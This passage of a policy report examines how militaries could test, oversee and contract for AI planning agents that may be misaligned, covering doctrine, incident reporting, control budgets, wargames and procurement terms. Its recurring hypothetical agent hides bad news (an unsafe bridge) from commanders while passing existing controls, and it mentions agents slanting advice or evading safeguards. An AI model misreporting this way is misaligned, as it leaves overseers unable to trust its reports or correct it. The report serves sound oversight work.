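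Still, if a person needs ten minutes to check a plan against its sources, 30,000 plans take 5,000 hours. All 45 people, doing nothing else, would need about 14 working days for one model and one kind of task. They couldn't manage a second new model in the same month. Another AI model could check the plans, but it might share the habit the testers are looking for.

But one person could check the 30 targeted plans in five hours. A month is therefore enough to look for habits that testers already suspect, if somebody has written the exercises beforehand. It is too short to rule out rare faults that nobody has thought of, and probably too short to study a model's internal workings in much depth. Kane and Chaudhry report that in May the Pentagon went from one to eight suppliers on its most highly classified networks without a matching increase in evaluation staff. One tester could check 30 targeted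 plans for one model from each supplier in about a week.

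## What doctrine and command arrangements would have to change

Testers can't completely rule out misalignment in a model, so commanders and their staffs have to catch what the tests miss. Many officers would say they already can, since a misaligned agent is just one more unreliable subordinate. Armies have always had subordinates who flatter their superiors or leave out bad news, and they have ways of coping. Each staff section works from its own sources, a chief of staff looks for contradictions, and a commander who doubts a report can send someone to check.

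That argument is convincing as long as the staff keeps working that way. In US Army planning, the intelligence, logistics and engineer sections each keep their own estimate of the situation, and they compare possible plans before the commander chooses one. An engineer at that meeting would have mentioned the bridge. But an agent saves time largely by doing the comparison itself. If the officers then all rely on its summary, they will all tend to miss the bridge, as the movement officer and the convoy commander did earlier. So human command does limit misalignment, but less effectively as agents replace the people who would have noticed the problem.

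### The division's plan under present rules

| Step | Who acts | What they see | Why the bad plan gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The agent | All the files, including the engineers' report | Guidance on planning software is mostly voluntary |
| Staff review | Planning officers | The draft and the agent's summary | Every statement in the draft is true |
| Approval | The commander | A briefing based on the draft | The plan matches what she asked for |
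| Execution | Convoy and artillery officers | Their orders | The orders are clear and lawful |
| Review afterward | Whoever asks why the ammunition was late | The convoy's log | The bridge explains the delay |

The commander is accountable for the plan, and the officers who reviewed it answer to her, so they all have a reason to check it. After the battle, the same accountability gives the officer who recommended the plan a reason to accept the bridge as the whole explanation. Nobody would have to report an AI incident either, because Memorandum 11 defines incident response in terms of degraded performance and lost data, and the agent had neither.

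### Defining failure and incident

A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues quote, already contains some of the missing language. It defines loss of control to include a system that "pursues goals that are different from those intended by human designers or operators", which a system could do without malfunctioning.

The phrase would work less well as a reporting rule, because an officer can't see a system's goal the way they can see what a plan leaves out. "Designers or operators" is also ambiguous when a supplier and an army want different things from the same model.

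Doctrine could handle this with two definitions. A *failure* would include a system competently pursuing a result the commander did not intend. An *incident* would be any case an officer can observe in which a system left out or distorted information that would have changed a decision, or acted beyond its permissions, whatever the cause and whether or not anyone was harmed. The division's staff could then report the missing assessment without having to explain the agent's behavior. Counting omissions and distortions only when they would have changed a decision should keep out most trivial reports.

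California's Senate Bill 53 is a civilian precedent. Stix and colleagues note that it counts loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of advanced models should identify and report. A supplier can therefore have a reporting duty that its military customer lacks.

### How much an agent may do alone

Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the permissions it needs for its task, a rule known in computer security as least privilege. They also warn that a very capable future system might persuade poorly informed users to grant it more. *Converging Risks*, a Federation of American Scientists report (2026) based on workshops with over 300 people, calls for approval rules for military decision support that get stricter as the risk rises, along with independent review and audit logs.

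Sahoo would add an "irreversibility budget". Each action gets a score from 0 (easy to undo) to 1 (permanent), and the agent must stop and ask once its total reaches a limit the commander has set. With a limit of 5, an agent could make twelve changes scored at 0.4 each, and the thirteenth would exceed the limit. This addresses a weakness of case-by-case approval, under which small, authorized steps can add up to something nobody can undo.

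Sahoo rates the overall quality of control by the lowest of six measures, including the unspent share of this budget and how well the agent responds to corrections. Below 0.6, the agent may take only reversible actions. Below 0.4, it needs permission for each one, and below 0.2 it can no longer act on its own. Software outside the agent enforces these limits, so the agent can't argue its way around them.

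Sahoo's example of eight surveillance drones contains a slip. The overall score falls to 0.58 during the mission and recovers to 0.86 by the end, but by then the budget measure has dropped to 0.71. An agent can't restore budget it has used, so the overall score can't rise above 0.71 unless the commander raises the budget, and she would have to more than double it to reach 0.86. In a real system, a score that recovers on its own could hide how much irreversible action an agent had taken.

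The division's agent would also pass most of these controls. Writing a draft is reversible, so an agent restricted to reversible actions could still leave the bridge out of its draft. One of Sahoo's measures compares the agent's stated beliefs with the operator's, but an operator who got her beliefs from the agent's summary will agree with the agent. Doctrine would therefore have to grade a document by the decision it supports.

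| The agent's task | If the agent gets it wrong | Suitable authority |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize reports an officer has already read | The officer corrects it | Works alone, with spot checks |
| Move stock between depots | Staff reverse it within hours | Acts alone up to a set limit |
| Draft a plan for a battle | Nobody can undo it once the battle starts | Drafts only; officers check the key judgments |
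| Send orders to fire | People may die | None, or only within limits the commander set beforehand |

### Separate sources, and practice without the model

Before approving a plan, the commander could name the few judgments it depends on, such as whether the road can carry the ammunition. An officer who hasn't read the agent's summary would then check each one against the original records. Five checks of an hour each would take up 5 of the 42 hours that an agent saved in an earlier example. Napoleon did something similar when he sent trusted officers to look at distant units for him, a practice historians call the directed telescope. People have to write the list of judgments, because an agent that leaves the bridge out of its summary might also leave the road off the list.

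Staffs would also need to practice planning without the agent. The governability principle requires that people can switch a system off, but a staff that has forgotten how to plan by hand won't want to. Suppose a practiced staff needs 48 hours to write a plan without the agent, an unpracticed one needs 80, and the enemy will attack in 60. Both staffs can switch off a suspect agent, but only the practiced one can do so and still finish a plan before the attack. In 2015 the US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars because an enemy might interfere with satellite signals. The equivalent for planning staffs would be an exercise in which the umpires remove the agent halfway through without warning.

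### Reporting and stand-downs

One aviation practice worth copying is reporting without blame. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system in which pilots and controllers report mistakes and near misses, and the US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Military safety investigators can likewise promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements to punish them. A similar promise would make it easier for the division's staff to admit that they had approved a plan without reading the engineers' report.

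Pooled reports could also reveal what no single headquarters can see. Suppose 40 headquarters each find one omission in a year, and half the material in their files is bad news. Ordinary error should produce about 20 omissions of bad news among the 40, so a safety office that counted 36 would have good reason to suspect a learned disposition. (It would also have to audit a random sample of plans, because people notice missing bad news sooner than missing good news.)

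Aviation's other useful practice is the stand-down, a halt in use while investigators look for the fault. After an Osprey crashed off Japan in November 2023 and killed eight airmen, the US military grounded every Osprey for about three months, then let them fly again with restrictions. Other types of aircraft could keep flying, but halting the model inside Maven could interrupt planning in many headquarters on the same day. Under Hegseth's 30-day target, suppliers might also replace the model three times during a three-month investigation. Investigators would have to find out whether the newer versions came from the same training, and the stand-down might have to cover them too.

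### What nuclear vetting can and can't offer

The US military screens people who work with nuclear weapons through its Personnel Reliability Program. Commanders and medical staff review their health and conduct, keep watching them afterward, and can suspend anyone from nuclear duty as soon as a doubt arises. Colleagues are expected to report worrying behavior.

A commander who doubts a model should be able to suspend it from convoy planning without proving that it is misaligned, just as a technician can be suspended from her job without proof that she is disloyal.

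Most of the rest applies poorly to models. Investigators know roughly what to look for in a person, such as debt, drinking or a grievance, but they have no comparable list for a model. A model has no career to lose, so the prospect of punishment may not deter it. Unlike technicians, copies of a model are likely to share the same faults, so suspending one copy and bringing in another would achieve nothing. Models are easier to vet in one respect, because testers can put the same model in the same situation a thousand times.

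### Exercises that rehearse loss of control

The most detailed public rehearsal is a RAND game called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the game, beginning in spring 2025. Each took two hours and needed no preparation. Players acted as the senior officials who advise the president on national security. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and analysts filled the rest. In one run, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts.

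The game began with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and spread around the world, and were taking over factories for unknown reasons.

The players' advice depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move forces to preempt China around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's immediate help locking down networks. They could hardly do both, so they looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centers and hardening military communications.

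The players found that the government had little ability to shut down selected systems. In all four runs they wanted some way to attack the rogue agents but didn't know how, and their ideas went as far as electromagnetic pulse weapons. They asked for rules of engagement for such a threat and for a back channel to China set up in advance.

RAND designed the game to find out what officials would want in a crisis, and it gives no indication of how likely one is. The larger limit for a defense ministry is that the agents belonged to nobody, so no player had to decide whether to switch off a model her own forces were relying on. The danger was also obvious from the start because people had died. A separate RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), also recommends that governments and developers build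 strong safety cultures, which would matter more in the division's case than a plan for a global emergency.

A game at Stanford's Hoover Institution in fall 2025 dealt more closely with a military's own systems. *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, a participant's account, describes how the game ended with the United States and China on the brink of war, and uses it to illustrate how a defensive AI system could push a crisis out of control. A headquarters could run a much smaller exercise in which umpires plant one misleading omission in an AI agent's plan, then watch who notices, whom they tell, and whether the commander stops using the agent.

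### Telling a rival

If a state's own system fires on a rival's ship without orders, the state would want to explain quickly that nobody ordered the attack, what it has done to stop the system, and whether more attacks might follow. But an aggressor could send the same message. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the attack was an accident, and that a deliberate attacker would claim an accident 80 percent of the time. An honest claim then raises the rival's estimate to only about 35 percent. If the state also gives up a military advantage in a way that only one deliberate attacker in ten would, such as by pulling back its other drones, the estimate rises to about 81 percent. Doctrine should therefore settle in advance what a commander may stop, withdraw or reveal.

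Speed makes this harder. *AI as Strategist*, which draws on a few experiments with a handful of models, describes AI agents trading dozens of moves a day and warns that human decision-makers may become "helpless observers". A message about the first move could arrive after the agents have made several more.

The United States and China have begun to set up a channel for such warnings. On September 21, 2026, ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported an American proposal for notices of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Five days later, both governments announced a channel in nearly identical sentences, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints. The American version uses the term "SI incidents", after Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese version uses "AI incidents". A week later, Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency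 AI notification system with China* (2026) still described the system as something Washington would propose.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in mid-November nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel, what counts as an incident, or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical accident for an attack. Huxiu's *中美建立AI对话机制背景* (2026), a Chinese commentary, adds that the two sides haven't agreed on who decides whether a threat is serious. It suggests that the false report about a Chinese ship prompted the channel, because CNN broke that story two days before the talks. Neither government has made the connection.

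It is also unclear whether the channel covers military systems. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the talks for the United States and that the two countries plan a separate memorandum on military crisis communications. An incident with an army's own model could be covered by neither the channel nor the memorandum, especially if the army has no duty to report it to anyone at home.

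After the leaders met again in November, Bessent said both had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement would rule out a system that starts a war by itself, but not the division's plan, which a human approved, or an agent that learned to slant its advice toward escalation and persuaded a general. Neither of these would trigger an alert, because the government would believe it had given the order.

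### The Autonomous Warfare Command and the cost of caution

The Pentagon is now designing a command in which it could try some of these changes. Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30 as the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Its approved mission, which Vincent quotes, is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" with industry. The officials in charge were due to give the services directions on robotics careers by December 4. They plan to consult Congress about the command's legal authorities by the end of the month, nominate a commander by January 7, and reach initial readiness by October 1, 2027.

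None of the reported milestones concerns control, incidents or stand-downs. The schedule is one page long and mainly about drones, so it is weak evidence of what the command will eventually do. But each milestone could be used to address these subjects. For example, the new career fields could include investigators who specialize in AI incidents, and the first level of readiness could require units to show that they can operate if a model is withdrawn.

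A single headquarters would make it easier to pool reports and order a stand-down across the whole force. But the command is also supposed to get "service-like authorities", which would presumably let it equip forces as well as direct them. The command would then have to ground systems it had rushed into use. An independent safety office with the power to order a stand-down would reduce that conflict of interest.

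Officers who want faster decisions can fairly object that every check gives the enemy time. Planners of a three-day operation may have five hours for checks, but a drone defending a ship against missiles has seconds, and the ship could be sunk if the drone had to wait for permission. The commander of such a system has to set limits on the area, duration and number of shots before launch, and accept that nobody will review each shot.

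Withdrawing a model in the middle of a battle can also lead to deaths. If a staff discovers that its agent has hidden one problem, and working without it would mean two days of planning by hand under attack, the commander should probably keep using the agent and have officers check its key judgments. But commanders nearly always have some urgent reason to keep a useful system running, so an exception for emergencies could easily become normal practice. The rule could let the commander keep the agent until the fighting eases, provided she records the reason and reports the incident. Someone outside the battle would then decide whether to return it to her for the next battle.

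## What procurement would have to change

A commander who doubts a model can suspend it, but the contract might require the ministry to keep paying for it. Investigators can ask how the model learned to leave out the bridge, but the supplier might have no contractual duty to answer questions about training.

### How the Pentagon buys a model

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 13 AI purchases in the spring, four of them at the Pentagon. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes a trade-off between speed and control. An agency that writes its own requirements can choose its terms, but officials at one department said an ordinary contract can take two years. An agency that accepts what a company already sells, often through an existing contract, gets the product sooner but has less say over the terms.

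The Pentagon can also use "other transaction agreements", which are mostly exempt from federal purchasing rules. In July 2025 it signed one with each of four leading AI companies, worth up to $200 million apiece. GAO had earlier found that such agreements risk reducing accountability and transparency.

A civilian purchase by the disaster agency FEMA resembles the division's case. FEMA wanted generative AI to help local communities write plans for limiting disaster damage. It used an existing contract to meet its deadlines, and officials told GAO that, as a result, they couldn't require the vendor to test the planning features after the award.

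The supply chain can be long, too. Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026) lists Nvidia, Oracle and Amazon's cloud business, as well as OpenAI and Google, among the eight companies that the Pentagon admitted to its classified networks in May. Some of them may therefore mainly supply computing. A software company such as Palantir may stand between the model's developer and the headquarters. The division's contract could then be with a firm that knows little more about the model's training than the division does.

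Memorandum 11 gave the Pentagon until October 3 to revise its purchasing procedures so that it can bring in advanced models quickly. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) predicts that the memorandum's goals, including assurance, will become contract requirements.

### What the buyer can see

The supplier and the ministry each hold part of the evidence about a model. The supplier knows what training rewarded and what its own tests found. When the model runs on a classified network, only the ministry has the prompts, the plans and the record of what happened afterward. Tracing the missing bridge back to a reward for pleasant plans would require evidence from both.

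A ministry can always read a model's output, but it can read the model's written reasoning only if the supplier makes it available, and studying the model's internal activity requires much deeper access. Even a ministry that runs the model on its own servers may have no right to study that activity. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, questions whether the Pentagon has the data it needs to check proprietary systems and monitor their performance. Officials on the Maven program told GAO that they held a two-day meeting about data rights and still needed more training on the relevant contract clauses.

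### How closely projects follow the existing guidelines

In October GAO published a second report, on whether the Pentagon follows its own guidelines for "Responsible AI". GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* traces these to the 2020 ethical principles and a 2021 memo with six tenets, which cover matters such as oversight and testing. For its survey, GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. They included all the main armed services, two intelligence agencies and Cyber Command, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main results:

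- Four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the tenets.
- Seven said that the system's outputs would be continuously monitored after deployment, and three didn't know.
- Six had identified risks in operational use, and four had not.

The four that found no risks may be more worrying than the six that found some, because almost every military system has risks.

GAO warned that its ten cases can't represent the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and probably had more. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, a result of four out of ten would fit a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. The survey also ended in August 2025, before GenAI.mil opened. It shows that some projects went ahead without the guidelines in their requirements, but not how common this is or how well the newest models fare.

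The Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI don't mention misalignment, and they aren't binding. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, said in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that promotes the tenets had filled three of its ten positions by February, or one for every 126 reported uses of AI. The Marine Corps said the tools for applying them weren't available on classified systems, where a battle-planning agent would probably run. An Air Force respondent complained that suppliers weren't transparent about the data, algorithms or characteristics of their proprietary models. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations on staffing and coordination but had not carried them out by October 22.

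So a new contract term on misalignment would need people to enforce it, and at present there are very few.

### Section 1533 and its 500-user threshold

Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defense act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), requires a Pentagon team to finish a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 1, 2027. The Pentagon must then assess every "major" AI system by January 1, 2028.

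The framework has to cover performance, testing, security and ethical principles, along with documentation of how developers built a model. The team could use the documentation requirement to ask which behaviors training rewarded. But the section binds the Pentagon, so a supplier would have to answer only if its contract required it.

A system counts as major if it meets three conditions:

- It is part of, or materially affects, an information system that is rated high-impact or that would cause serious harm if compromised.
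- At least 500 people in the Pentagon use it each year.
- It supports military operations, training or planning, or the department's administrative work.

The definition excludes systems that the Pentagon uses only for research, development or testing and has not deployed.

Suppose 80 officers use the division's planning agent. It supports operations but falls short of the 500-user threshold. The underlying model may also run on GenAI.mil and easily meet the threshold there, but the section leaves unclear whether the agent counts as a separate system. An assessment of the model's office work would reveal little about how it behaves when it handles stock records and engineers' reports for an impatient commander.

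The number of users is a poor guide to harm, because one bad battle plan can do more harm than thousands of bad memos. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems, in the most consequential roles, might have only a few users. The threshold still has some use, since assessors can't examine everything and a fault in a popular tool can spread widely. A better rule would keep the threshold for office tools but require assessment of any system that plans operations or can act without approval, however few users it has.

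The dates are another weakness. If a supplier replaces its model every month, the version the Pentagon assesses in July 2027 will be six versions old by January. But the framework must set "time periods for validating" models, so the team could require a new assessment after each major update without going back to Congress.

### Security law and the October bill

Section 1513 of the same act binds suppliers more directly. The Pentagon must write a framework of security standards for AI, then amend its purchasing rules, or do something similar, to apply the standards to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI. Apollo Research notes that the framework must include continuous monitoring and procedures for reporting incidents. These measures could help with a model that an insider or an enemy had poisoned. If the model developed the same behavior in ordinary training, its supplier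 might have nothing to report, because nobody had breached security.

A bipartisan bill that Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in October would narrow this gap. As Vincent describes it, the bill would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more to disclose their security practices, who has access to their models' weights, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or took "unprompted autonomous actions". They would have 72 hours to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, and seven days to report worrying behavior. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

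This is the closest any of the procurement measures comes to covering a learned disposition. But the bill is called the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, and its stated purpose is to protect against risks from contractors' security practices. In describing it, Senator Banks spoke of adversaries and insider threats, while Senator Gillibrand spoke of powerful AI without "commonsense guardrails".

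Two details could limit what the Pentagon learns. The seven days begin when a company discovers that an issue is material, so a company that is slow to reach that conclusion gets more time. And a small firm that adapts a large company's model for military planning might fall below the $100 million threshold, even though the firm's own training could have taught the agent to leave out bad news.

The bill was proposed in October, and the annual defense act is an obvious way to pass it. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed versions of the fiscal 2027 act (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). In early November, industry groups were still asking Congress to use the act to renew a law on sharing information about cyber threats (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through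 defense authorization*, 2026).

The House version of the FY2027 NDAA may make new contract terms harder to impose. Its section 803 would limit which clauses from the purchasing regulations apply to commercial products (Field 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*). If that covers commercial AI models, the Pentagon might have to negotiate terms on misalignment with each supplier. Both versions would also give the government broader default rights in contracts so that the military can repair its own equipment. Those rights probably would not cover a model's training records, because they are meant for repairs.

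Another bipartisan bill, from November, would create a review board for cyber and AI incidents, and lawmakers are proposing safeguards for federal AI agents, according to DiMolfetta's *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (2026). An outside board could help when neither the supplier nor the headquarters wants to find fault with itself.

Congress may find it harder to learn what suppliers report to the Pentagon. On November 20, President Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House immediately when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch, according to Crowell & Moring. They must also withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers privileged. A supplier that warned the Pentagon about a deceptive model could therefore be barred from showing Congress the warning.

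### Six terms for a contract

If the Pentagon counted misalignment as a risk, it could ask for six things when it buys a model. The table's last column is inferred from each party's interests.

| Term | What it could reveal about the division's agent | Main cost | Likely opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of test results and incidents | Other users have seen the model drop bad news | Staff time; risk of leaks | Suppliers worried about rivals and lawsuits |
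| Access for government or independent testers | The model registered the weak bridge but left it out | Experts with security clearances; secure computers | Suppliers guarding their models; security officers |
| Notice and retesting of updates | The habit arrived with a new version | Delay; keeping old versions running | Suppliers; officials with deadlines |
| Acceptance limits set before purchase | The agent omits bad news too often for planning work | Writing exercises early; perhaps fewer bidders | Suppliers; program managers |
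| Records of the agent's actions | It opened the engineers' report before writing the plan | Review time; one more secret to protect | Staffs that don't want their mistakes on file |
| Right to suspend use without penalty | Nothing directly, but officers can act on a suspicion | A somewhat higher price | Suppliers that want steady income |

**Disclosure** works badly if a buyer only counts incidents, because a supplier that never searches for them will have none to report. Anthropic found its cybersecurity incidents only by searching old test records. The contract should require the supplier to report how thoroughly it searched, and should protect it from punishment for an honest warning. After the dispute with Anthropic, a supplier might fear that the military would take a warning such as "our model shouldn't plan convoys yet" as another attempt to restrict it.

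The access term is probably the hardest to staff. Officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed in its spring review said they had too little access to technical experts. Independent testers could help, but few are likely to have the clearances to work with a division's files. A reasonable compromise is for independent testers to study the model in the supplier's laboratory, using invented files, while government testers study the agent on the classified network.

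Acceptance limits can pass an unacceptable agent or fail an acceptable one. Suppose the contract allows an agent to hide bad news in at most 2 of 30 planning exercises. An agent that hides it 20 percent of the time would still have about a 4 percent chance of passing. An agent that hides it 5 percent of the time, which the ministry might tolerate, would have about a 19 percent chance of failing, and its supplier could fairly ask for a retest. The contract should describe the kinds of exercise in advance but keep the actual ones secret, so that the supplier can't train its model to pass them.

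Records are cheap to store. If an agent's record of a task averages one megabyte, a million tasks a month take up about one terabyte, which fits on a single disk. Reading the records takes much more work, so a ministry would have to sample them and examine the most important plans. The contract should also stop the supplier, or a software company between the supplier and the ministry, from treating the records as its property.

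The right to suspend a model need not cost much either. Suppose a model earns its supplier $1 million a month and has a 5 percent chance each year of being suspended for three months. The supplier's average loss would be $150,000 a year, which a price increase of about 1.25 percent would cover. A supplier that demanded far more might just be cautious, but it might also know something about its model that the buyer should ask about.

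### A clause on model updates

The updates term is the one most likely to collide with the Pentagon's current policy, so it is worth drafting. A clause might read:

> *The supplier will deliver each new version to the ministry at least 14 days before public release, with a list of changes to its training and standing instructions and any known cases of concerning behavior. The ministry will run the agreed tests and decide on each use within 30 days of public release. The supplier will keep the old version available and unchanged until 90 days after the ministry accepts the new one. If the new version exceeds an agreed limit, the ministry may refuse or restrict it without penalty. If the supplier proposes an urgent fix, the ministry will answer within 24 hours.*

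Suppose a new version hides bad news in 6 of the 30 exercises, when the old version did so in 1 and the limit is 2. The ministry could release the new version on GenAI.mil for memos and summaries and keep the division's planning agent on the old one. Staff would get the newest model within Hegseth's 30-day deadline, and testers would have had 44 days with it.

That timetable depends on early delivery. A supplier that feared leaks might refuse to hand over a model before its public release, leaving testers only the 30 days. Officials could also read Hegseth's target as covering every use, including planning. The clause and the target would then conflict whenever a model failed its tests, and the Barrier Removal Board might resolve the conflict by waiving the Pentagon's own requirement to test. The supplier would still owe the list of changes and the old version.

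Keeping old versions is the clause's main expense. With a new version every month and 90 days of overlap, the supplier would have to maintain about four versions at once, and computing capacity on classified networks is limited. The ministry could reduce the expense by keeping old versions only for its most sensitive uses.

The clause is compatible with "any lawful use", because only the ministry can restrict the model. If the supplier also wanted the right to withdraw a version it considered dangerous, that would create a conflict, and the Pentagon would surely refuse, citing Memorandum 11. The 24-hour reply lets the supplier quickly propose a fix and leaves the decision with the government.

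An "any lawful use" term also makes disclosure more important. A buyer that rejects a supplier's limits still needs to know about any failures that prompted those limits, and can ask for that information in the same contract.

### Smaller allies

A small European army may buy the same model as the Pentagon but spend only a tiny fraction as much, so the supplier has little reason to give it special access or keep an old version running for it. The army might have to accept the standard commercial terms, and its right to suspend the model would be less useful without a second supplier.

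Such allies could buy together. NATO acquired a version of Maven for its own operational headquarters in 2025, so common purchasing of such software is already possible. If a good set of planning exercises takes 2,000 staff hours to write, ten allies sharing the work would each spend 200. They could also ask for a simpler contract term that requires the supplier to send them any unclassified warning about the model that it sends the Pentagon.

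Section 1533 requires procedures for the Pentagon to use assessments by other US agencies, and allies could adopt a similar practice among themselves. They should not rely entirely on American assessments, because the Pentagon may not share its results and its tests will mostly be in English, with American doctrine and files. An ally should at least repeat the exercises in its own language with its own kind of reports.

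British buyers start from a stronger position because JSP 936 already requires them to justify their confidence in outside components. If a supplier has signed the EU's code of practice, an ally in the EU could ask for the supplier's loss-of-control assessment. The supplier has already had to prepare one, so even a customer with little bargaining power has a reasonable chance of getting a summary.
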